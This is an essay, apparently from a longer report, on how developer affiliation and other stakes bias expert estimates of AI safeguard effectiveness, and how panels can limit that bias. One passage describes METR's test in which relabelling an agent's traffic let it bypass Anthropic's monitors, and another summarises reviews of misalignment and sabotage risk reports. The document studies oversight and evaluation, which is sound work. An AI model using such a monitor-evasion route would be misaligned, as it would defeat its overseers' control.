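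The National Academies also point out that people may reject even a correct judgement if it comes from someone with a stake in it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* similarly attributes much of outside testers' legitimacy to their independence. A regulator may be unable to use an accurate estimate if it can't defend the choice of expert.

### The case against developer-affiliated experts

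In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer releases a model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, so anyone who would profit from the release gains from a low estimate. Clymer and colleagues worry that red teamers with shares in the company won't try their hardest, because a successful attack could delay the release. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) raises a similar concern about in-house evaluation teams, which may face pressure to certify a product too early when the company is racing to capture a market.

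A developer also loses if its safeguard fails in public, so it has some interest in accuracy. But revenue from a release arrives soon, while a catastrophe may never happen, and most of its victims would be outside the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites economic work on the problem that those who carry out a risky activity know the most about its risks but may invest too little in understanding or reducing them.

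A stake distorts an estimate only if people lean towards the answer that suits them and the evidence leaves them room to do so. Experiments are needed to show how far experts lean. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed example of motivated reasoning had an innocent explanation. In their view, people might reach a convenient conclusion because it seemed the most plausible, given what they already believed. An engineer who has watched her classifier block thousands of attacks might rate it highly for the same reason.

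Experts have room to let their preferences shape their estimates. When the two groups in SaferAI's pilot study disagreed about malware, either answer could pass as honest, so an expert who preferred one could easily have justified it.

The argument also assumes that the rest of the panel can't correct the error. Kalkar and colleagues give good grounds for this assumption. The companies hold the data and logs, control access to the models, and largely control what gets tested, who tests it and what the public learns. If an engineer says that the logs contain few successful jailbreaks, a biologist on the panel has no way to check.

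Finally, the argument assumes that a panel can manage without the developer's people. This is the assumption that developers have most reason to dispute.

### What only insiders know

Developers can argue that only their engineers know how a safeguard works, where it has failed and what its logs contain, so even an impartial outsider without that knowledge would be guessing. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) partly support this argument, noting that the staff who run safety systems may know things that nobody has written down. They also describe METR's March 2026 test of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from one product, Claude Code, so changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it bypass the monitors entirely. METR judged that some of the weaknesses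 it found would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

But an outsider, a METR employee, found several previously unknown weaknesses during three weeks of testing the system with access like that of Anthropic's staff. The work required access to the system but not employment at the company. The system monitors Anthropic's own agents, not its customers, but the same is probably true of testing a classifier that screens for misuse.

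Developers decide who gets such access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, so outsiders' ignorance is partly the developer's choice. A company that withholds its logs can't fairly argue that only its own staff are well enough informed. It may have good reasons to withhold them from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access to close the gap between what evaluators and the company know. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Until such access is common, a panel that needs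 an estimate quickly will often depend on the developer's engineers for the facts.

Outsiders can also contribute knowledge that insiders lack. Even the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments may supplement a company's expertise as well as add independence.

The reply also applies to only part of the risk model. Engineers' logs don't show how many people want to start an epidemic or how many would die in one.

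Even for the parameters that engineers know best, the reply shows only that a panel should hear from them, not that they should set the number. Someone with access could check a fact like "we banned 200 accounts last year", while "we catch 75% of misusers" is an estimate based on such facts. Asking engineers only for facts wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because motivated reasoning affects what people remember. For example, an engineer describing past failures may think first of the ones she repaired.

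### How the use of a number changes the interest

Whether a developer gains from a high or low estimate of a safeguard's effect depends on how the estimate will be used. A company that has to show that a released model is below a risk threshold gains from a high estimate. If a regulator applies the gross disproportion test and asks the company to add a costly identity check, the company gains from a low estimate of what the check would achieve. In both cases, the company gains from a low estimate of the risk without the safeguard. In the second case, this is because a lower risk leaves less harm for the check to prevent.

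For example, suppose misuse causes expected harm of $100 million a year, and the check would remove 40% of it at a cost of $100 million. The cost is 2.5 times the benefit, and the company may well have to pay. If its experts halve their estimates of both the baseline harm and the check's effect, the estimated benefit falls from $40 million to $10 million. The cost is then ten times the benefit, and refusing looks much more reasonable.

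The baseline for a new safeguard is the risk that remains with existing safeguards in place. A company resisting the identity check therefore gains from a high estimate of how well its existing classifier works. It could argue at the same hearing that the classifier is excellent and the check nearly useless, and both claims might be true. A company that already runs an expensive safeguard and wants the law to impose it on rivals gains from high estimates of both the safeguard's effect and the baseline risk. Organisers can't tell whether an expert gains from a high or low estimate until they know what decision it will inform.

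The decision also determines how much a small exaggeration matters. Suppose there would be 100 expected deaths a year without a safeguard, and the attempts it stops are as dangerous as those it misses.

| Share of attempts stopped | Deaths prevented | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 |
| 95% | 95 | 5 |

Raising the estimate from 90% to 95% increases the estimated risk removed by only 5.6%, but it halves the estimated residual risk. The change would hardly affect a judgement about whether the whole safeguard was worth its cost. However, if the threshold were six deaths a year, the model would fail at 90% and pass at 95%. Few panellists who favoured 90% would call 95% unreasonable. For a weaker safeguard, raising the estimate by the same five points, from 50% to 55%, reduces the estimated remaining deaths by only a tenth. Threshold decisions are therefore most vulnerable to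 slight exaggeration when the safeguard is strong.

Small exaggerations also build up when a model multiplies its inputs. In the earlier four-number model (attempts, chance of success, share not stopped and damage), an expert who makes each number too low by a factor of 1.5 underestimates the harm by a factor of

1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

An error of a factor of 1.5 wouldn't necessarily look suspicious in any single number, since the two groups in SaferAI's pilot differed by a factor of about 1.8 on one question without any known difference in their interests. If the four errors were each a factor of 1.5 but independent, and as likely to be high as low, some would cancel out, and the typical error in the product would be a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. Errors don't cancel if the same interest pushes them all in the same direction, so adding more employees of the same company wouldn't help if they all leaned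 the same way. If a developer-affiliated expert supplied only one of the four numbers, the error from this source would stay at a factor of 1.5.

### What other experts stand to gain

Everyone else on a panel should face the same test. The directions in the table below are inferred from how each group gets its money or support, and nobody has measured them.

| Expert | Possible gain | Favoured estimate of the threat | Favoured estimate of the safeguard's effect |
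|---|---|---|---|
| Threat specialist funded to study the threat | More grants | High | No clear direction |
| Red-teaming contractor paid for each success | Bonuses | No clear direction | Low |
| Red-teaming contractor who wants repeat business | The next contract | Low | High |
| Safeguard vendor | Sales | High | High for its own product |
| Rival developer | Customers, and lighter rules for the whole industry | Low | Low for this company's safeguard |
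| Campaigner for stricter rules | Support for the cause | High | Low for existing safeguards |
| Campaigner against stricter rules | Support for the cause | Low | High for existing safeguards, low for proposed ones |

Red-teaming contractors can have conflicting interests. The imaginary developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues pays its contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, and drops those who do much worse than the others. This gives contractors a reason to get past the safeguards, but those who hope to be hired again also have a reason not to embarrass the client. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of their own securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. The comparison fits best where the developer chooses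 the tester and can easily replace it.

Testers who charge nothing may still want developers to invite them back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, can't prevent developers from using future access to pressure testers.

Evaluators can also have products or services to sell. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need the same access as employees, and says it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself. The page also advertises Apollo Research's tool, Watcher. The argument may well be right, and METR's findings at Anthropic support it, but Apollo Research would gain if developers accepted it.

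A laboratory that studies engineered epidemics will probably find it easier to raise money if such epidemics seem likely. But people also choose to study threats they already consider serious, so a panel of biosecurity specialists might give high estimates even if funding had never influenced any of them. Similarly, engineers who think safeguards are hopeless may be less likely to make a career of building them. Declarations of funding won't reveal this kind of selection.

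Ideological commitments are harder to identify. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many supposedly independent evaluators have close links both to the AI industry and to charities concerned with existential risk. One of his examples is the head of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, who has advised OpenAI, run an AI programme at a philanthropic organisation and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Such links could bias an estimate in either direction, since a company usually gains if the danger looks small, and a charity founded to reduce it gains if the danger looks large. Bak-Coleman has strong views of his own, and dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". Kalkar and colleagues call for more research on how to assess political and ideological conflicts.

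The same test can apply to everyone even though some stakes are larger than others. A biologist whose next grant application might be slightly easier has much less to gain than an engineer with millions of dollars in shares.

### Three borderline cases

Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone who has had connections with an AI developer, because so few people have the relevant expertise. Organisers therefore need to assess what kind of conflict each candidate has and how large it is.

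Suppose an expert left the developer last year and still owns shares in it worth $2 million. If she expects a delayed release to reduce their price by 5%, she has $100,000 at stake in an estimate that could cause the delay. She has a clear conflict of interest, and her shares make her a developer-affiliated expert even though she no longer works there. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule, under which people must also step aside if an immediate family member directly holds equity.

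Selling the shares would end that conflict, but she might still be loyal to her old work, resent her old employer or hope to return. Bak-Coleman complains that the AI Evaluator Forum's guidelines don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. He gives the hypothetical example of a company founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation organisation, and gets a job offer from her while he is evaluating the company.

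Suppose an AI company's grant pays for two of an academic's students and comes up for renewal next year. The grant might well satisfy the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which rule out evaluation organisations that AI companies own or govern, that do other significant business with them, or that accept payment contingent on their findings. Nobody is paying her for a particular answer, but she has a conflict of interest if the people who decide on the renewal would dislike a low estimate of their safeguard, because she stands to lose from giving one. The conflict would be weaker if the grant had ended, or if an independent body awarded the company's money. Even a small grant can matter, since the National Academies cite research suggesting that small gifts can influence decisions.

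An engineer who has publicly criticized the safeguard, but still works for the company and owns its shares, has the same conflict of interest as her colleagues, because her opinions don't change what she stands to gain or lose financially. However, she has reached a conclusion that could cost her money, which suggests that her financial interest doesn't control her judgement.

However, she may have acquired new interests. She will look foolish if the safeguard performs well, and she may get the budget to build a replacement if it performs badly. These interests would bias her in the opposite direction from her shares, but there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out exactly. Organisers should also ask why they want to invite her, because if the reason is her criticism, they are choosing an expert for the answer she is likely to give.

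## How far a stake shifts expert judgement

Comparing engineers who own shares in a developer with engineers who don't would reveal little about how owning shares affects their estimates. The shareholders probably know more about the safeguard, and some may have joined the company because they thought its safeguards worked. To isolate the effect of a stake, researchers have to assign stakes at random.

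### Forensic experts with an assigned side

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, studied this in forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Some American states can keep detaining a sex offender after his sentence ends if a court finds him dangerous enough, and each side may hire an expert to score the risk he poses.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* explains how the researchers made the assignment believable. They offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the tests experts use in these cases. In return, the practitioners agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of files. Weeks later they came back, met a real lawyer and scored offenders. The study paid 108 experts, who all received the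 same four files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution, others for the defence.

The experts used two tests. On the Psychopathy Checklist, they judged traits such as a lack of remorse and gave a total score out of 40. The other test, a version of the Static-99, is based mostly on facts such as the offender's age and past convictions.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that prosecution scores on the checklist were about three points higher on average, and that the gap exceeded six points in nearly a third of the pairings of opposing experts.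 Some experts showed no bias. Murrie remarks that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun," though he thinks most people in this work do try to be objective.

The experts' situation was fairly close to that of a safeguard engineer on a panel. They were experienced and paid, and they used incomplete evidence to judge the risk of a serious harm. But their stake was tiny compared with a shareholding, and they had no history with the offenders, whereas an engineer may have spent years on her classifier. Both differences suggest that her judgement would shift further. However, she also knows far more about the classifier than the experts could learn about an offender from a file, which leaves less room for bias.

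In the experiment too, the bias was much larger on the more subjective test, the checklist, than on the Static-99, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Similarly, in a safeguard assessment, estimating how many novices would think of trying a red team's trick leaves more room for judgement than counting the hours the red team needed.

Applying the result to AI safeguards takes some guesswork, but it gives an idea of scale. Suppose that each side in the largest result had moved half of the 0.85 standard deviations away from a neutral answer, and that a developer's employees lean as far. Suppose also that experts' estimates of the share of attempts that a safeguard misses have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log-10 scale, or a factor of two. The employees' lean is then 0.425 × 0.3 = 0.13, which is a factor of about 1.3, and an honest 10% becomes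 about 7.5%. If they also estimate attempts, success and damage, with spreads of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the leans add up to

0.425 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.72

and they understate the harm by a factor of about 5.3. (This uses the largest gap in the experiment, so a typical one would do less damage.)

Real court cases also show large gaps between the two sides. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) starts from the finding that experts for the state had reported much higher checklist scores than experts for the defence. In such cases, however, lawyers choose their experts and experts choose their cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to do evaluations for the defence. A gap between a developer's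 experts and a campaign group's experts would likewise reflect both the effect of having a side and the experts' reasons for picking it. The experiment matters because it removed the experts' choice of side and still found a gap.

### Reading the same evidence from different sides

Murrie's experts never learned which score was correct, and a sceptic could say that they were just giving the client what it wanted. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that tested what people privately believed. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. Both sides read the same 27 pages from a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They then tried to agree on a settlement, with real money at stake and costs that rose if they delayed.

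Before negotiating, each plaintiff and defendant guessed what a judge who read the same documents had awarded. The other side would never see the guess, and the researchers paid a small bonus if it came within $5,000 of the judge's figure, so nobody could gain from bluffing. The plaintiffs' guesses still averaged about $14,500 more than the defendants'.

A second experiment varied only when people learned which side they were on. The two sides' guesses differed by about $18,600 when people knew their side before reading the documents, and by about $6,900 when they found out afterwards. The share of pairs that failed to settle was 28% in the first group and 6% in the second. Both groups had the same interests when they made their guesses, so most of the bias must have come from how the first group read the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein call this selective evaluation of information. In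 a further experiment, asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case sharply reduced the gap.

These volunteers resembled a safeguard engineer much less than the forensic experts did. They had no expertise and had learned their side only a few minutes earlier. The timing experiment is still worrying, because an engineer is always in the position of the people who knew their side first. She has read every log and red-team report as someone whose job is to make the safeguard work, and selling her shares the day before the panel meets wouldn't change how she read them.

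Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania. Teachers' unions and school boards each listed the nearby districts they considered comparable to their own. The districts on the unions' lists paid about $700 a year more on average than those on the boards' lists, although both sides could have looked up the same salaries. A list like this can favour one side even if every figure on it is accurate. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides whose classifier to compare with its own, or which past attacks count as similar to the one under discussion.

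The plaintiffs and defendants stood to win or lose money themselves. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied people who merely work for someone with a stake. Participants played the buyer and seller of a company and the auditors on each side, and gave both public and private valuations. Affiliation with one side easily influenced their judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The public and private valuations agreed so closely that Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

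This was also role-play, so it is weak evidence of how far an engineer's estimate would move. But it casts doubt on two simple remedies: keeping employees' answers private from their company and paying them for accuracy. Both would help if an expert is hiding her real opinion, but much less if that opinion has already shifted.

Asking experts whether their stake affects them is also unreliable. A study by Loewenstein and others, as described by Carnegie Mellon University, found that doctors' opinions of a conflict-of-interest policy depended on whether it was meant for their own profession. Financial planners showed the same bias more strongly.

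### When people test their own product

*Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) pooled studies of three tests that predict whether offenders will reoffend, including the Static-99. The correlation between test scores and later offences was 0.37 in studies by the tests' creators and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. If half of offenders reoffended and a test labelled half of all offenders high-risk, it would classify 68.5% of them correctly at the first correlation and 64% at the second. The gap remained after the researchers left out the studies that first introduced each test.

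In one respect this is the closest match to developers judging their own safeguards, because the researchers were measuring how well their own test predicts danger. However, they were not randomly assigned to it, and they may have got better results because people who wrote a test score it more carefully than others do. A safeguard might also work better when its designers run it than it does in the product. Both figures would then be honest, but only the lower one, for the product, would belong in a risk model.

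Medicine has the most evidence on companies testing their own products. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 0.83 times as likely to reach conclusions that matched their own results, though only six papers had examined this and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.70 to 0.98.

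The higher success rate does not by itself prove bias, because companies may choose to test the products most likely to work. Senior author Lisa Bero nevertheless called the evidence of bias "definitive", according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain innocently, since a sponsor's choice of product affects both. The size of a drug's effect matters more for a risk model than a verdict of success or failure, but the review could not give a pooled estimate of it. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that 19 papers had examined effect size, but their data were reported too differently to combine and their results varied.

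The review covers trials, not expert estimates, so it provides no direct evidence of how an engineer would answer on a panel. It is more informative about the evidence that the whole panel reads. Medical Xpress lists the ways in which a sponsor can shape a study, from framing the question to reporting only the favourable results, and an AI developer can use all of them. It can choose which harmful requests the red team tries, how long the team has, what counts as a success and which tests to publish. Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks for flawed methods could not explain the industry bias. A panel of professors with no connection to the company could therefore read a report that looks sound, average their estimates carefully and still reach a result biased in the company's favour.

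### The Space Shuttle estimates

A famous disagreement of this kind was much larger than any in the experiments. The physicist Richard Feynman described it in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the shuttle Challenger. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew as high as about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

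NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or one in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' rate it was

1 − (0.99¹³⁵ + 135 × 0.01 × 0.99¹³⁴) = 0.39

or 39%, so their figure fits the record well.

The comparison wasn't controlled, though. Managers and engineers differed in what they knew as well as in what they stood to gain, and Feynman was writing after the 25th flight had ended in an explosion, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic. He suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and keep its funding, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. The 1,000-fold gap between the estimates doesn't show whether the managers deliberately misstated the risk or were ignorant of it.

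The case is useful for choosing a panel because the engineers' estimate was about right, even though they too worked for NASA and their careers depended on the shuttle. They are also the people in the case who most resemble safeguard engineers. Working for an organisation evidently doesn't always distort a person's judgement of its risks, at least among people who handle the failures themselves. An AI company may therefore do better to have a safeguard engineer speak for its safeguards than a vice-president.

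### What outside reviews of an AI company have found

Outside reviewers have checked several of Anthropic's estimates of the risk from its own models. These reviews mostly concern misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, rather than misuse by people. But they are among the few cases in AI where a developer and an outsider have judged the same risk.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment was unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm if it occurred. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this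 mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Two experts can agree on the total risk while disagreeing widely about the safeguards. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model would attempt serious harm and be capable of it, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would then fail. A reviewer estimates 0.2% and 50%. Both get a total risk of 0.1%, so the reviewer can honestly write that she agrees. If both then put the first probability at 20% for a later model, the developer's estimate of the total risk becomes 2% and the reviewer's becomes 10%. An organiser who wants to know how well a safeguard works would learn almost nothing from their original agreement.

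METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by earlier models was low and again cited their limited capabilities. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to find misalignment. In May METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research, but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

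These matching estimates were not independent. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Reviewers who start from a company's figure and argument tend to end up near them, as the reviewers of the bioterrorism model did after reading its author's reasoning. METR also has interests of its own. It takes no payment for this work, but companies give it free usage and access to their models. Still, the pattern is the same as the one Lundh and colleagues found in medicine, where the sponsors' conclusions went further than their results.

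The difference was clearer over how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

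This could happen without anyone at Anthropic believing anything false. The private estimate was candid, with a caveat that its central figure was more likely too high than too low. The public sentence was both accurate and reassuring. The evidence could support different conclusions, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. For a panel, the difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters little until somebody sets a threshold at two.

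One disclosure in the August report did concern a misuse safeguard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, recounts that Anthropic revised its assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons after finding a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic still judged the risk to be low. Its earlier assessment had been too favourable to its own safeguard, as one would expect given its interests. But ignorance explains the mistake just as well, and Anthropic published the correction even though it was embarrassing. The case shows most clearly that insiders can have large gaps in their knowledge of their own safeguard.

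### When the people with a stake were closer

Evidence from AI forecasting suggests the opposite. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to expect whatever these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

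The outsiders' forecasts were wrong by large margins. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

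Company leaders profit when investors expect rapid progress, so their overestimates served their interest. Their predictions were still more accurate than those of people with nothing to gain. They had seen unreleased models and were predicting the results of their own companies' work, which they could partly control.

This evidence has limits. Todd's scoring is informal, and he was one of the forecasters he scored. Progress in that period was also faster than most people expected, so anyone who habitually predicted fast progress would have looked good regardless of what they knew. And an estimate of a safeguard's effect is a different sort of claim from a forecast of progress. If a chief executive promises a more capable model, everyone can see within a year or two whether he was right, but if he overrates a safeguard against a rare catastrophe, events may never reveal the mistake. His incentive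 also changes direction, because he gains when people expect the model to do a lot for customers but little for attackers.

Even so, the comparison shows that ignorance can do more harm than a stake. Which matters more depends partly on how many people the organiser can recruit. The formula for panel size given earlier, √(b² + s²/n), also applies here, where *b* is the error that a group shares and *s* is the personal error of its members. Suppose that employees share a bias of 0.18 on the log-10 scale, about a factor of 1.5, and have small personal errors of 0.2 because they know the system. Outsiders have personal errors of 0.5. They may have no shared error, or share a blind spot of 0.3, a factor of two, like the forecasters who all underestimated AI.

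| Who estimates | Typical error of one person | Typical error of nine people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with a shared lean | Factor of 1.9 | Factor of 1.6 |
| Outsiders with no shared error | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Outsiders with a shared blind spot | Factor of 3.8 | Factor of 2.2 |

With these numbers, an organiser who could ask only one person should ask an employee. A panel of nine outsiders is slightly better than one of nine employees if the outsiders have no blind spot, and clearly worse if they have one. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Averaging removes personal errors, so the choice for a large panel depends on whether the insiders' lean is bigger than the outsiders' blind spot.

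Where employees have no special knowledge, as with the number of attempts, their estimates would be biased without having smaller individual errors to compensate. Employees may well be the better source for evasion cost or the time to repair a weakness. Even there, a regulator might prefer outsiders, because the employees' bias would usually make a released model look safer than it is, and the regulator may consider that worse than an equal error in the other direction.

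None of these studies compared estimates of the same safeguard's effect from people inside and outside an AI company, which would be the most direct evidence. Researchers could do this with Murrie's design by hiring AI red teamers and security specialists, giving them all the same test logs, and telling half that the developer was paying and half that a regulator was. Each would estimate how many hours the next red team would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% level, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. That means about 22 per group for the largest gap among the forensic experts, and about 90 for a gap half as large. SaferAI's panel of nine would probably have been too small to detect either. The researchers would soon learn how many hours the red team actually needed, so they could also see which group's estimates had shifted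 away from the truth, which was not possible with the files on the four offenders.

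## Using developers' knowledge while limiting their influence on the estimate

Regulators in other fields have long relied on the companies they regulate for facts. The people who know a nuclear plant best usually work for its owner, and a drug company may hold the only data on a new drug. Organisers of AI panels can borrow those fields' methods for keeping a company's interests from influencing estimates, though there is little evidence on how well most of them work.

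### Leaving developers' staff off the panel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) advises that organisers should not ask for estimates from employees of the companies the commission licenses, or from people who get substantial support from those companies, unless their knowledge is unique in the technical community.

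In AI, that exception could exempt every safeguard engineer from the rule, because each has unique knowledge of her own company's classifier. Organisers can avoid this by applying the rule to each parameter separately. Excluding engineers from the estimate of attempts per year loses no expertise, since they know no more about it than other people do. Excluding them from the estimate of repair time could make it much less accurate. In the invented comparison in the previous section, nine outsiders with a shared blind spot did worse than nine employees with a shared lean.

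The European Food Safety Authority's 2017 policy on independence generally makes experts wait two years after working for a company before they can join a panel on that company's field, and lets them take no more than 25% of their research funding in the field from private sources. Under a similar funding limit, the academic whose students an AI company pays for could serve if the grant made up no more than a quarter of her research funding in the field. But two years is a long time in AI. Someone who left Anthropic in December 2024 would only now become eligible, having left five months before the company activated the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections.

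A ban does not remove every bias either. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report for the health economics society ISPOR, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) warn that experts with no explicit conflict of interest may still overrate the chance of a good outcome or favour evidence that fits their beliefs.

### Declaring interests

Disclosure lets organisers use every expert, including those with conflicts of interest. Each expert states their interests, and the organisers and readers make allowance for them. The NRC asks every candidate to state in writing any conflict that exists or that others might perceive.

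A declaration is of limited use if readers don't know how the estimates were made. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 submissions that companies made to the British body that decides which treatments the health service should pay for. Twenty-three included some form of expert elicitation, covering 173 parameters, but only four gave specific details of the method. An AI developer's safety case could easily have the same gap. If it cites "expert assessment" for a detection rate of 75%, readers need to know how many experts the company asked, how it chose them and whether it left out anyone's answers.

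Even a full declaration of interests can make estimates less accurate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to guess the value of jars of coins. The volunteers saw each jar briefly from a distance and received advice from other participants who had examined it closely. Advisers who were paid more when the volunteers' guesses were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average, while those who were paid more when the guesses were high suggested about $20. When the researchers told the volunteers that their advisers were paid more for high guesses, those advisers raised their suggestions to about $24. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse with disclosure than without it.

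The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected a discount, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. Either could happen on an AI panel, where a biologist also has only a limited view of the safeguard. If an engineer declares her shares and then says that the safeguard stops 95% of attempts, the biologist cannot tell whether to discount that to 94% or to 80%. The experiment probably overstates the danger, since its advisers had no professional reputation to lose and nobody questioned them. It still suggests that organisers should use declarations to decide what each expert may do, rather than leave the other panellists to correct for the bias.

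### Separating facts from estimates

Earthquake specialists have the most developed system for doing this. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States relied on expert judgement and reached significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an electricity industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) sets out the current version. A conflict of interest doesn't necessarily disqualify anyone from a SSHAC study, but each person's role limits what they can do.

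| Role | Task | Limit | Who might do it for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the study and uses the result | Can't intervene once work starts, except over schedule and deliverables | The developer |
| Resource expert | Presents data, including its gaps | Doesn't interpret what the data mean for the risk | A safeguard engineer |
| Proponent | Argues for a particular model or value | Takes no part in weighting the alternatives | Another safeguard engineer, or an outside critic |
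| Evaluator | Questions the others, then chooses and weights the models | Must judge all models impartially, including their own | Independent AI red teamers and threat specialists |
| Peer reviewer | Checks the procedure and the evaluators' reasons throughout | Judges whether the reasons are adequate, not whether they agree with the result | Specialists with no other part in the study |

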